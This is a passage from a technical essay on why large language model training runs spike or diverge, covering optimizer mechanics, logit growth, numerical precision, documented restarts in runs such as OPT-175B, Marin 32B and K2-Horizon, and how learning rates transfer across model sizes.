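It can also replace some experiments. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes developers checking that certain faster versions of an operation leave the loss identical to the last bit. Foreman uses a 50-step test of this kind whenever his team merges outside changes into its training software, which it did 46 times in seven weeks. An exact match over a short test can rule out many mistakes at once, while a statistical comparison might need dozens of full runs to rule out a small effect.

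This works only for changes that should not affect the arithmetic. A new learning rate or architecture alters the numbers from the start, and the two deterministic runs then drift apart like any others. Each run is repeatable, but its result is still one draw from the range that different seeds would produce. Researchers testing whether the new recipe is better on average still need several seeds.

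The result of a deterministic training run is fixed before it starts, as with Rule 30, but the only known way to learn the exact final weights is to carry out the training.

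## What causes loss spikes and divergence

Loss spikes also happen on healthy hardware, and a bad one can ruin a run. Researchers have traced many of them to the optimizer or to numbers inside the network that grow too large. Once developers understand the causes, they may be able to predict whether a run will fail, or at least make failure unlikely.

### Brief spikes, wide spikes and late divergence

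Many loss spikes do no lasting harm. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a model with 65 billion parameters, calls spikes with no significant effect benign and long, destructive ones malignant. Training produced many spikes, including two major malignant ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from Ant Group, similarly distinguishes narrow spikes, which barely affect the model, from wide ones, which can damage both its performance and the stability of the run. In the largest run in *K2-Horizon* (2026), one spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, while another raised it from 0.9 to 5.4 and had not fully subsided 400 steps later.

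Late divergence is potentially the most expensive failure because it happens after the developer has used most of the compute. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes "time-bomb spikes", in which a run looks healthy for most of training, then the loss starts to rise and never comes back down.

### The basic stability condition

The simplest cause of instability is a step that is too long for the curvature of the loss. On a one-parameter quadratic with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the loss shrinks only if

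$$0 < h < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Above the limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

With many parameters, the direction with the sharpest curvature becomes unstable first. On a pure quadratic, the loss would then grow without bound. In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and it often falls again once they start to oscillate. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that the curvature in ordinary gradient descent tends to rise to the stability limit of about 2/η and stay near it, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Crossing the limit briefly therefore causes only small oscillations, and a spike requires something that keeps the curvature above the limit.

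### How Adam can cause a spike

Bai and colleagues found such a cause in Adam, the optimizer used for Pythia-410M. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the formula leaves out a correction that matters only early in training. Dividing by √v makes the effective learning rate η/√v. Averaging the gradients also dampens the bouncing, which raises the limit on curvature. For one parameter, the stability condition becomes

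$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t}}\,h < 2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the right-hand side is 38. The left-hand side can grow even if the curvature and the learning rate stay constant, because v shrinks as training succeeds. Bai and colleagues divide the process into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients in some layers become small, so v decays and the effective learning rate rises.
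3. The effective learning rate passes the limit, and the gradients start to grow. But v consists mostly of old values and continues to decay, so the steps keep getting longer and the loss spikes.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
5. The run drops back below the limit and the loss falls again.

The third stage can last a long time because v changes slowly. If β₂ is 0.999, each new squared gradient has a weight of 0.1 percent, so a gradient has to be about 32 times as large as √v to double v in one step. If β₂ is 0.95, the gradient has to be about 4.6 times as large as √v.

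Bai and colleagues tested this on the loss w²/2, where ordinary gradient descent is stable at any learning rate below 2. Adam spiked at much lower learning rates, and η/√v was always close to 38 just before each spike, as the formula predicts. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, instability began at step 782, but v kept shrinking by about 1 percent per step until step 845. At that pace, the effective learning rate would have risen another 37 percent after passing the limit. With β₂ = 0.5 and β₁ = 0.6, v kept up with the gradients and the loss only oscillated.

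A lower learning rate does not prevent the spike in this toy case, because v then shrinks further before the spike. They also proved that, without momentum and with β₂ close enough to 1, several common ways of gradually lowering the learning rate cannot keep the run below the limit forever.

Language models showed the same pattern. A transformer with about 10 million parameters spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in some layers shrank to 0.999003 of its previous value at each step. This almost equals the model's β₂ of 0.999, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. Bai and colleagues then trained a 187-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. It spiked repeatedly at a β₂ of 0.999 and less often at lower values. Because changing β₂ changed how often the model spiked, this is good evidence that a slow v causes spikes. Many developers already use a β₂ of 0.95 or less. But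 Chen and colleagues used 0.95 and still provoked both spikes and late divergence, so a slow v cannot be the only cause.

The quadratic example is also a poor guide to which settings are safe. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained six small models with many combinations of β₁ and β₂ and mapped which ones spiked. On a quadratic loss, the boundary between spiky and smooth training was roughly 1 − β₂ = 15.6(1 − β₁)³. In the six models, it was close to a straight line, 1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁), with a different C for each model. At a β₁ of 0.9, their fit for the quadratic puts the boundary at a β₂ of about 0.987. For a small transformer that learned division modulo 53, the boundary was at about 0.73, so even a β₂ of 0.95 was on the spiky side.

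Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss around a confident, correct model. The loss is nearly flat in a narrow region and rises steeply outside it, so a single update can move the weights from the flat part to the steep part. The curvature at the current weights therefore doesn't show how steep the loss is one step away. Most of their models learned small tasks almost perfectly, which language models don't do in pretraining, so the boundary could be quite different for a large run.

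### Attention logits

Spikes can also come from logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A transformer applies softmax to logits in two places, and in both the logits can grow out of control. In the attention layers, they determine how much each token influences the processing of the others. In the output layer, they determine the probability of each possible next token.

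An attention logit is the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, which the network computes with separate weight matrices. If every weight in both matrices doubles, the logits quadruple. When Moonshot AI's Kimi team trained a model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention logit soon passed 1,000. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), logits that large usually lead to instability, including loss spikes and occasional divergence. The team was using Muon, a newer optimizer than Adam. Models learned more per token with Muon in the team's tests, but they also had this problem more often. The team hypothesizes that Muon's updates, because they are equally strong in every direction, are more likely to keep enlarging the same parts of the weight matrices.

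Developers limit attention logits in several ways. Soft-capping squeezes each logit into a fixed range with a smooth function, but the Kimi team objects that the product of query and key can still grow very large before the cap applies. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) notes that Google switched from soft-capping in Gemma 2 to QK-Norm in Gemma 3. QK-Norm did not suit Kimi K2, however, because the model's memory-saving form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use.

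The team therefore developed QK-Clip, which rescales the weights. After each update, QK-Clip takes the largest logit S that each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) produced on the current batch. If S is above 100, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, it halves both sets of weights, which reduces the logit to 100. The team calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip".

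Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the attention heads needed clipping at least once. After that, all of them stayed below the limit of 100 without clipping. In a test on models with 3 billion parameters, a stricter limit of 30 made almost no difference to the loss.

Nobody trained a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so we don't know how much of the run's stability came from clipping. The run still shows that large runs can avoid loss spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in an entire run and attributes this to close monitoring and fixes based on it.

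Gradient clipping, a more general safeguard, scales down any gradient whose total size exceeds a threshold, often 1. It helps against a sudden extreme gradient but does not directly limit Adam's steps. Adam divides by √v, so a small gradient can still produce a large step if √v is even smaller. *K2-Horizon*'s largest run used gradient clipping, which took effect on at most about 1.5 percent of steps, but still had spikes throughout.

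### Output logits and late divergence

Chen and colleagues used QK-Norm in all their runs so that they could study the output layer separately. This layer has a vector of weights eᵢ for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the product of eᵢ and a vector u that the rest of the network computes from the text. The gradient for eᵢ is

$$(p_i - y_i)\,u$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the y's, so the gradients for the whole vocabulary sum to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the eᵢ vectors.

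With Adam, the average drifts. Rare tokens have small values of v, so dividing by √v enlarges their updates more than those of common tokens, and the updates no longer sum to zero. The logits all drift with the average. Higher learning rates and longer training both allow more drift.

This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But chips usually compute the logits in bfloat16, which rounds large numbers coarsely. Between 1,024 and 2,048, it can represent only every eighth whole number. Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27 and 73 percent. Subtracting 1,025 from both gives −1,025 and −1,024. bfloat16 rounds both to −1,024, so the probabilities become 50 percent each.

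To test whether rounding causes late divergence, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount under the usual rule. They varied only the precision of the output layer. In the usual mixed-precision setting, the program stores the weights in 32 bits but multiplies in bfloat16. In the lowest setting, it also stores the output layer's weights in bfloat16. The table gives the number of runs, out of five seeds, that diverged late.

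| Precision of the output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 |
| Mixed | not tested | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| bfloat16 only | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, but none diverged. In the lower-precision runs, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. Logit growth therefore seems to cause divergence only in combination with rounding error, at least over this length of training.

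Computing the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct remedy, but it is slow because this layer is one of the largest multiplications in the model. Three cheaper methods limit the logits instead. The best known is z-loss, which Google introduced with its PaLM model. It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$10^{-4}\,(\ln Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If ln Z is 100, the penalty is 1, which is a large addition to a typical loss of 2 or 3, so the optimizer pushes the logits back toward zero. Many recent training recipes use z-loss, including the open Marin project's, and Marin got substantially worse results in tests without it. Another method, μ-centering, subtracts the average of the eᵢ vectors from each of them after every step.

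Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer with stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD-M) and keeping the rest of the network on Adam. SGD-M averages recent gradients but does not divide by √v, so the updates still sum to zero and the drift does not start. Without Adam's rescaling, the steps for rare tokens would be too small, so SGD-M needs a separately tuned learning rate and a high momentum, 0.99 rather than the common 0.9.

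All three methods kept the rounding error small and prevented late divergence in the 28-million-parameter mixed-precision runs, with five seeds each at a learning rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues then trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens at seven learning rates. At the highest rate, 0.3, Adam failed even with a specially tuned output layer and either z-loss or μ-centering, while SGD-M remained stable. However, when the output layer used only bfloat16, SGD-M ended with a noticeably higher loss than z-loss or μ-centering.

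They also compared the methods on brief spikes, using models without the adjustable scaling factors that many networks have in their normalization layers. With these factors, brief spikes disappeared in all five seeds they tested. At 404 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.15, the average final loss over five seeds was 3.92 with Adam alone, 3.21 with z-loss and 3.18 with SGD-M. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.6 with Adam alone and roughly 0.005 with SGD-M. Instability can therefore greatly increase the variation between seeds, and removing it makes the final loss much easier to forecast. At 1.4 billion parameters, SGD-M again gave the lowest loss of the four methods, but they ran only one seed and tested brief spikes rather than late divergence.

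Every failure in these experiments was deliberately provoked with high learning rates. The brief spikes occurred at 0.07 or more, and the main tests of late divergence at 28 million parameters used 0.1. By comparison, Pythia-410M's learning rate peaked at 0.0003. The 404-million-parameter experiment started at 0.0003, but the late failures came at the higher rates. In the late-divergence experiments, Chen and colleagues also used smaller batches and turned off weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, because preliminary tests suggested that both changes make divergence happen sooner. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

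The Ant Group engineers provide some independent support, as they also blame divergence on numerical instability in softmax layers. They added a normalization step to the output layer and z-loss to the component that assigns tokens to different parts of the network, then trained a 290-billion-parameter model without divergence. But they introduced several fixes together, so their run does not isolate the cause.

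### Unstable settings and the moment of failure

These mechanisms help a developer predict which settings are unstable. In the 28-million-parameter runs in mixed precision, none of the five runs failed at a learning rate of 0.01, and all five failed at 0.1. The seed affected whether a run failed only at 0.03, where a forecaster could at best estimate the probability of failure. The range of learning rates where the seed matters is uncertain, because a setting with no failures in five runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 45 percent.

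A short trial can miss late divergence. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same small model showed no severe problems in a run of 4 billion tokens but deteriorated in one of 16 billion. The logits and their rounding error grow well before the loss does, so developers can get an early warning by recomputing some logits in 32 bits at any time and measuring the error. But Chen and colleagues offer no formula for the step at which divergence will begin.

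Predicting the step of an ordinary spike is harder. Bai and colleagues derived a test from how the loss changes in one step of gradient descent, where H is the matrix of curvatures:

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,|g|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{\top}Hg$$

The loss rises if this is positive, which happens when

$$\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{|g|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

The left-hand side is the curvature along the gradient, the direction in which the weights are about to move. For Adam, H is adjusted for momentum and √v. In one small network, monitoring both this curvature and the greatest curvature in any direction would have given five steps' warning of a loss spike. The greatest curvature passed the limit at step 179, but the loss spiked only at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient passed it too.

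Random batches made the measure noisy in Bai and colleagues' 10-million-parameter transformer, so they required it to stay above the limit for three steps in a row. This version matched all seven spikes. But the three steps are the previous, current and next one, so the test partly identifies a spike that has already begun. It also needs curvature calculations that take a very large amount of computation well above 200 million parameters. Signals that need less computation are not much better. In *K2-Horizon*'s largest run, the size of the gradient was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike.

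Spikes seem hard to predict from the data alone, because whether a batch causes one may also depend on the state of the model. Chen and colleagues examined the worst prediction during a spike in a 162-million-parameter model. The text ended in "Command" and the next token was "ery", but the model was almost certain it would be "ible", and its loss on that token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Yet when they skipped batches with extreme losses and restored the optimizer's earlier state, new spikes soon followed. They note that PaLM's developers had replayed the batches around a spike from a different checkpoint and seen no spike.

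The data can trigger a spike, but only when the weights and the optimizer's averages are already in a vulnerable state. In *K2-Horizon*, spikes often recurred within a few steps of the same place when engineers resumed from a checkpoint shortly before the spike, but not when they resumed from an earlier one. Predicting the exact step of a spike would require knowing the exact state of the run, and small differences change that state long before the spike. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, two 162-million-parameter runs differed only in their seed, and only one spiked.

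## Restarts and repairs in documented training runs

Nobody can predict the step at which a large run will spike, so engineers watch the loss and intervene when something goes wrong. Several teams have published records of these interventions, which show how often large runs have problems and how often engineers can fix them. Several of the teams also trained smaller models with similar recipes, so the records bear on premise 3, that smaller runs do not show what the large one will do.

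### OPT-175B and PaLM

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, between November 2021 and January 2022, and later released a 114-page logbook by the engineers on call. *OPT-175B*, a web page about the run, estimates that training was under way for 52 to 59 percent of that time. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) attribute at least 35 manual restarts to hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones.

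The loss diverged at times during OPT-175B's training. The engineers usually responded by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, so the learning rate did not follow a schedule planned in advance. They chose checkpoints after which the final layer's activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 and briefly replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, but switched back when progress soon stalled.

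Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 loss spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026). *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes how PaLM's developers rolled back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those just before and during it. The spike did not return, even when they later trained on the skipped batches, so the data alone had not caused it.

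Skipping batches worked less well for Chen and colleagues, whose small model soon spiked again. They restored the optimizer only to its previous or second-to-previous state, whereas PaLM's developers went back about 100 steps, which may have been far enough to escape the vulnerable state.

Molybog and colleagues at Meta also trained four models. The largest, with 546 billion parameters, had repeated loss spikes but usually recovered within about a dozen steps. The 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the models with 30 and 7 billion parameters never diverged explosively. This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the largest model's batches contained 32 times as many examples as the smallest model's, and Molybog and colleagues argue that large batches make this instability more likely.

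### Marin 32B

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its failures along with its models. In May 2025 it released an 8-billion-parameter model. Marin's retrospective describes the run as fairly stable with very few spikes, although the model did not use QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys in the attention layers. In a side experiment at a very low learning rate, however, the loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay did not help. The team then tracked the size of the weights in each part of the network, found that the output layer's weights were growing out of control, and fixed the problem with z-loss.

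The team included z-loss when it scaled the recipe to 32 billion parameters in June 2025, but again left out QK-Norm. Marin noted in a report written during the 32B run that trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had also been smooth without it. The 32B run used batches of about 34 million tokens, compared with 4 to 17 million for the 8B model.

It spiked much more often than the 8B run or the 70B trial. At first the loss recovered quickly each time, and outside advice ranged from reassurance to predictions of doom. Marin's retrospective on the run lists the attempted fixes:

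| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Clip gradients at 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Spikes continued |
| About 72,200 | Clip unusually large updates | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skip unusually large updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuild the optimizer's state | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| 80,000 | Replace Adam with Muon | Promising at first, then the loss kept rising |
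| 80,000 | Add QK-Norm | Spikes stopped |

The team had good reason to expect more from clipping updates, because unusually large updates always preceded the jumps in the gradient. The clipping was accidentally off for several thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the problem worse. The team then saw what it called the "Bad Spike". The jump was tiny, but the loss afterwards settled at a higher level than before, and nobody knew why.

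The last three rows of the table amount to a rough experiment, since all three attempts started from about the same point. In the last attempt, the team kept the existing weights, added QK-Norm and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss rose, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens (about 300 steps) according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion (about 200 steps) according to the earlier report. The spikes did not return in the next 80,000 steps, which is good evidence that QK-Norm solved the problem. The failed attempt with Muon is weaker evidence against that optimizer, because the team had not tuned it properly for this model.

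The team already knew that other developers had found QK-Norm helpful. It blames its own overconfidence after the smooth earlier runs and says it should have tested QK-Norm sooner. A more cautious researcher could therefore have avoided the problem without being able to predict it. But the team also notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better settings might have prevented the problem.

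The mistake that wasted the most compute came near the end of training and was unrelated to spikes. The team lowered the learning rate and switched to better data for 32,000 steps, then discarded that stage and repeated it. The discarded stage used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model. One reason for repeating it was a poor shuffling method that put related texts close together, which shifted the training loss without affecting the loss on separate test data.

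The training data also accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a standard prompt, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, even though leaked test questions would be expected to raise its score. The team attributes this to the leaked questions lacking certain calculation tags that the standard prompt contains, so the model assigned those tags very low probability. After the team repeated the stage with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data, the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. Nothing in the loss had indicated that the GSM8K score would be so low.

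One researcher kept the Marin 32B run going all summer while working mostly on other projects, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

### K2-Horizon

The most detailed public record of spikes comes from *K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report on six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. The K2 team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, counted spikes in all six runs with the same formula:

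$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here y is the loss at step t, m is the median loss over a recent window covering 1 percent of the run, and MAD is the median distance from m within that window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

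When engineers resume from a checkpoint, they discard any later steps and repeat that part of training. The team therefore counted spikes on the discarded branches separately from those on the branch that led to the final model. The team trained the largest model in two phases with different data mixes.

| Model | Steps | Spike episodes on the final branch | Spike episodes on erased branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
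|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

The 375B model needed 40 rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike. The longest went back 4,217 steps, or 0.9 percent of the run. The 184 episodes on erased branches in phase 1 represent fewer than 184 separate problems, because a spike that recurs when engineers replay the same steps is counted each time.

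An automatic monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes. If it found ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97 and a peak above 1.2, it resumed the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The program saved checkpoints every 250 steps. The team set no limit on how often the monitor could return to the same checkpoint, because an engineer could tell from repeated failures there that the checkpoint itself was suspect.

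Late in phase 1, around step 199,555, the loss rose twentyfold, to roughly 18, and training restarted from step 199,500. Six replays reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between there and step 199,542. After engineers rolled back to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike, but new spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

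On the final branch, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps in phase 1, so five failures in six attempts, all within a few steps of each other, cannot be a coincidence. After one or two failures, an engineer could have predicted fairly confidently that the next replay from step 199,500 would fail too, though not with certainty, since one replay passed and the original run had lasted slightly longer. The replays evidently differed in small ways, perhaps in rounding. These differences had only about 40 steps to grow before the trouble began, while the rollback to step 196,000 gave them more than 3,500. This fits the sensitivity experiments described earlier and may explain why deeper rollbacks worked when shallow ones did not.

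Predicting a spike before it has happened once is much harder. In the team's data, the size of the gradient gave only a weak warning, even in the last ten steps before a spike. In phase 1, each standard deviation above normal (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Two standard deviations would raise the chance of a spike at the next step from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 700, which is too low for a useful alarm. The team also suspects that the rise in the gradient is already part of the spike. Marin's observation that large updates always came first is consistent with the weak warning, because large updates may also occur many times without a spike.

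The learning rate is a better predictor of when spikes will be common. The 0.9B model's learning rate fell throughout training, and 91 percent of its spike episodes came in the first 40 percent of the run. The other models trained at their peak learning rate until the end of pretraining, and only 43 to 67 percent of their episodes came that early. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the team's previous model, whose learning rate also fell throughout, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40 percent of training. The team thinks the constant learning rate explains why spikes continued so late in the newer runs.

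### What smaller runs revealed

Four of the five smaller K2-Horizon models trained stably, so anyone who looked only at those would have underestimated the trouble with the largest one. But the 7B model needed 43 rollbacks, one of which went back 22,124 steps. The 32B model trained on the same batches in the same order but had only about a fifth as many spike episodes, so the data alone cannot explain the 7B model's problems, and instability did not simply increase with size.

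The comparison with the largest model also mixes the effect of scale with other differences in training. The largest model's batches were 1.7 times as large as those of most of the smaller models. It also lacked grouped RMSNorm, which limits extreme values inside the network and which the team credits with making four of the smaller models more stable. The instability might have been milder with the same recipe, although the 0.9B model also lacked grouped RMSNorm and trained stably.

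Marin's trials show that a few smooth runs are weak evidence that a recipe is stable. If a recipe had an even chance of becoming unstable in each run, two trials would both go well a quarter of the time. Rarer failures are even easier to miss. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites an experiment in which about one in ten runs of GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters, diverged within the first 5 percent of training. A single run of that recipe would probably show no problem.

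Teams have also used small runs to find problems before training larger models. Zhang and colleagues left parts of the Pile out of OPT's training data because they seemed to cause jumps in the gradient at 1.3 billion parameters. Marin again used small runs for its next large model, which has 535 billion parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the team first trained four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1 percent of the large run's compute. The team noticed abnormal gradient sizes and added z-loss to prevent divergence.

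Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the large model used both z-loss and a form of QK-Norm, and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. A few weeks into the run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was going "almost boringly well". Nobody trained the same model without these safeguards, so we cannot know whether the small runs prevented a failure. But the small runs are a reason to measure gradients and other internal quantities at that scale, where the loss may still look normal.

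### Repairs without a full explanation

Engineers can often repair a run without fully understanding what went wrong. During the training of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, rollbacks stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the spikes consistently coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these values worse. The developers separated the router's updates from those of the rest of the network and suppressed the extreme values directly. Training then remained stable, though they say the theory behind both fixes is still an open question.

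A training run can have a smooth loss curve and still need repairs. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, as did two smaller versions on 10 trillion tokens each. But AI Council's *Model Systems*, a summary of a talk about the project, says that the router began to collapse partway through the large run and that the developers responded with six changes at once. That may have been the safest way to save the run, but it makes it hard to tell which changes mattered. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes another problem that is easy to miss, in which some experts stop working while the router still appears to distribute tokens normally.

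All the large runs described here produced a usable model, which suggests that a spike or even a divergence rarely ends a run if engineers keep good checkpoints and can change the recipe. The true success rate is probably lower than these cases suggest, because developers have less reason to publish a detailed report on a run they abandoned. Repairs also make other outcomes harder to forecast, because a forecaster has to allow for compute lost to discarded steps and for changes nobody has thought of yet. Marin's 32B model finished with a different attention design from the one it started with, so a forecast based only on the original recipe would have been for a model the team never completed.

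## Sensitivity to the learning rate as models grow

A learning rate that suits a small model can make a larger one diverge. Trying ten learning rates on a frontier model is too expensive, so developers have to choose one from smaller runs. Premise 3, that small runs do not show what a large one will do, therefore depends partly on how well learning rates chosen this way work in large runs.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, measured how much a bad choice costs. They trained transformers of many sizes at seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, and defined learning-rate sensitivity as the average gap between the loss at each rate and the loss at the best rate:

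$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0)-\ell^*\big]$$

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss after training at rate η, ℓ* is the lowest loss at any of the rates, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. Capping the loss at ℓ₀ keeps one diverged run from dominating the average. With the paper's vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, ℓ₀ is about 10.4.

Suppose a model is trained at seven learning rates. It reaches a loss of 3.0 at the best rate and 3.1 at four others, and it diverges at the last two. If each diverged run counts as 7.4 above the best loss, the sensitivity is (0 + 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 7.4)/7, or about 2.2. If a fix lets the last two runs finish at 3.3, the sensitivity falls to 0.14. A high value therefore mostly means that some of the runs diverged.

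### Large-model failures in small models

At high learning rates, small models failed in the same ways as large ones. Without QK-Norm, the attention logits grew and the loss diverged in two models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand. The output logits diverged in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. QK-Norm and z-loss, which developers had already used on large models, also fixed the small ones. With QK-Norm, even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Researchers can therefore study these two instabilities and test remedies without a large cluster.

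Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a larger model's divergence before training it. In models without QK-Norm, they recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000 of 100,000, and found that every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to this value's growth with model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

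This was a single forecast, at a learning rate 25 times the one the K2 team later chose for its 3.7-billion-parameter model. The threshold also came from runs that had already failed. To see whether they could have found it another way, Wortsman and colleagues forced the attention logits of a 10-million-parameter model to various sizes. The model's loss got worse when the logits reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than the loss of a model that looks only at the previous token.

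A second trend was that gradients shrank as models grew. At 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3, they approached 10⁻⁸, the usual value of ε, the constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. When gradients are that small, ε is no longer negligible and makes the updates too small. The model did not diverge, but lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved its loss. The loss of smaller models alone would have given no reason to change ε.

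### A lower best rate and a narrower range

When people say that large models are more fragile, they may mean that the best learning rate falls as models grow, or that the range of usable rates around it narrows. A fall in the best rate is only an inconvenience if it follows a known rule, but a narrower range would leave less room for error even when the rule is right. Learning-rate sensitivity alone cannot distinguish the two, because it averages over a fixed range of rates and can rise either when the best rate moves toward one end of that range or when more rates fail.

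There is strong evidence that the best learning rate falls as models grow, at least for networks set up in the usual way. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its layers widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons. The K2 team swept learning rates across small language models, with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, and found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters. *K2-Horizon* lists the peak rates the team then chose for its dense models. The last column shows the rates obtained by applying this rule to the smallest model's rate.

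| Model | Parameters, excluding embeddings | Chosen peak rate | Rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 0.0008 | (starting point) |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 0.0004 | 0.00039 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 0.0003 | 0.00028 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 0.00015 | 0.00013 |

The team used the rule to choose the learning rates and did not report testing others at full scale, so the close match does not independently confirm the rule. Following the rule also did not guarantee stable training, since the 7B model needed far more rollbacks than the 3.7B model, which trained at a higher learning rate.

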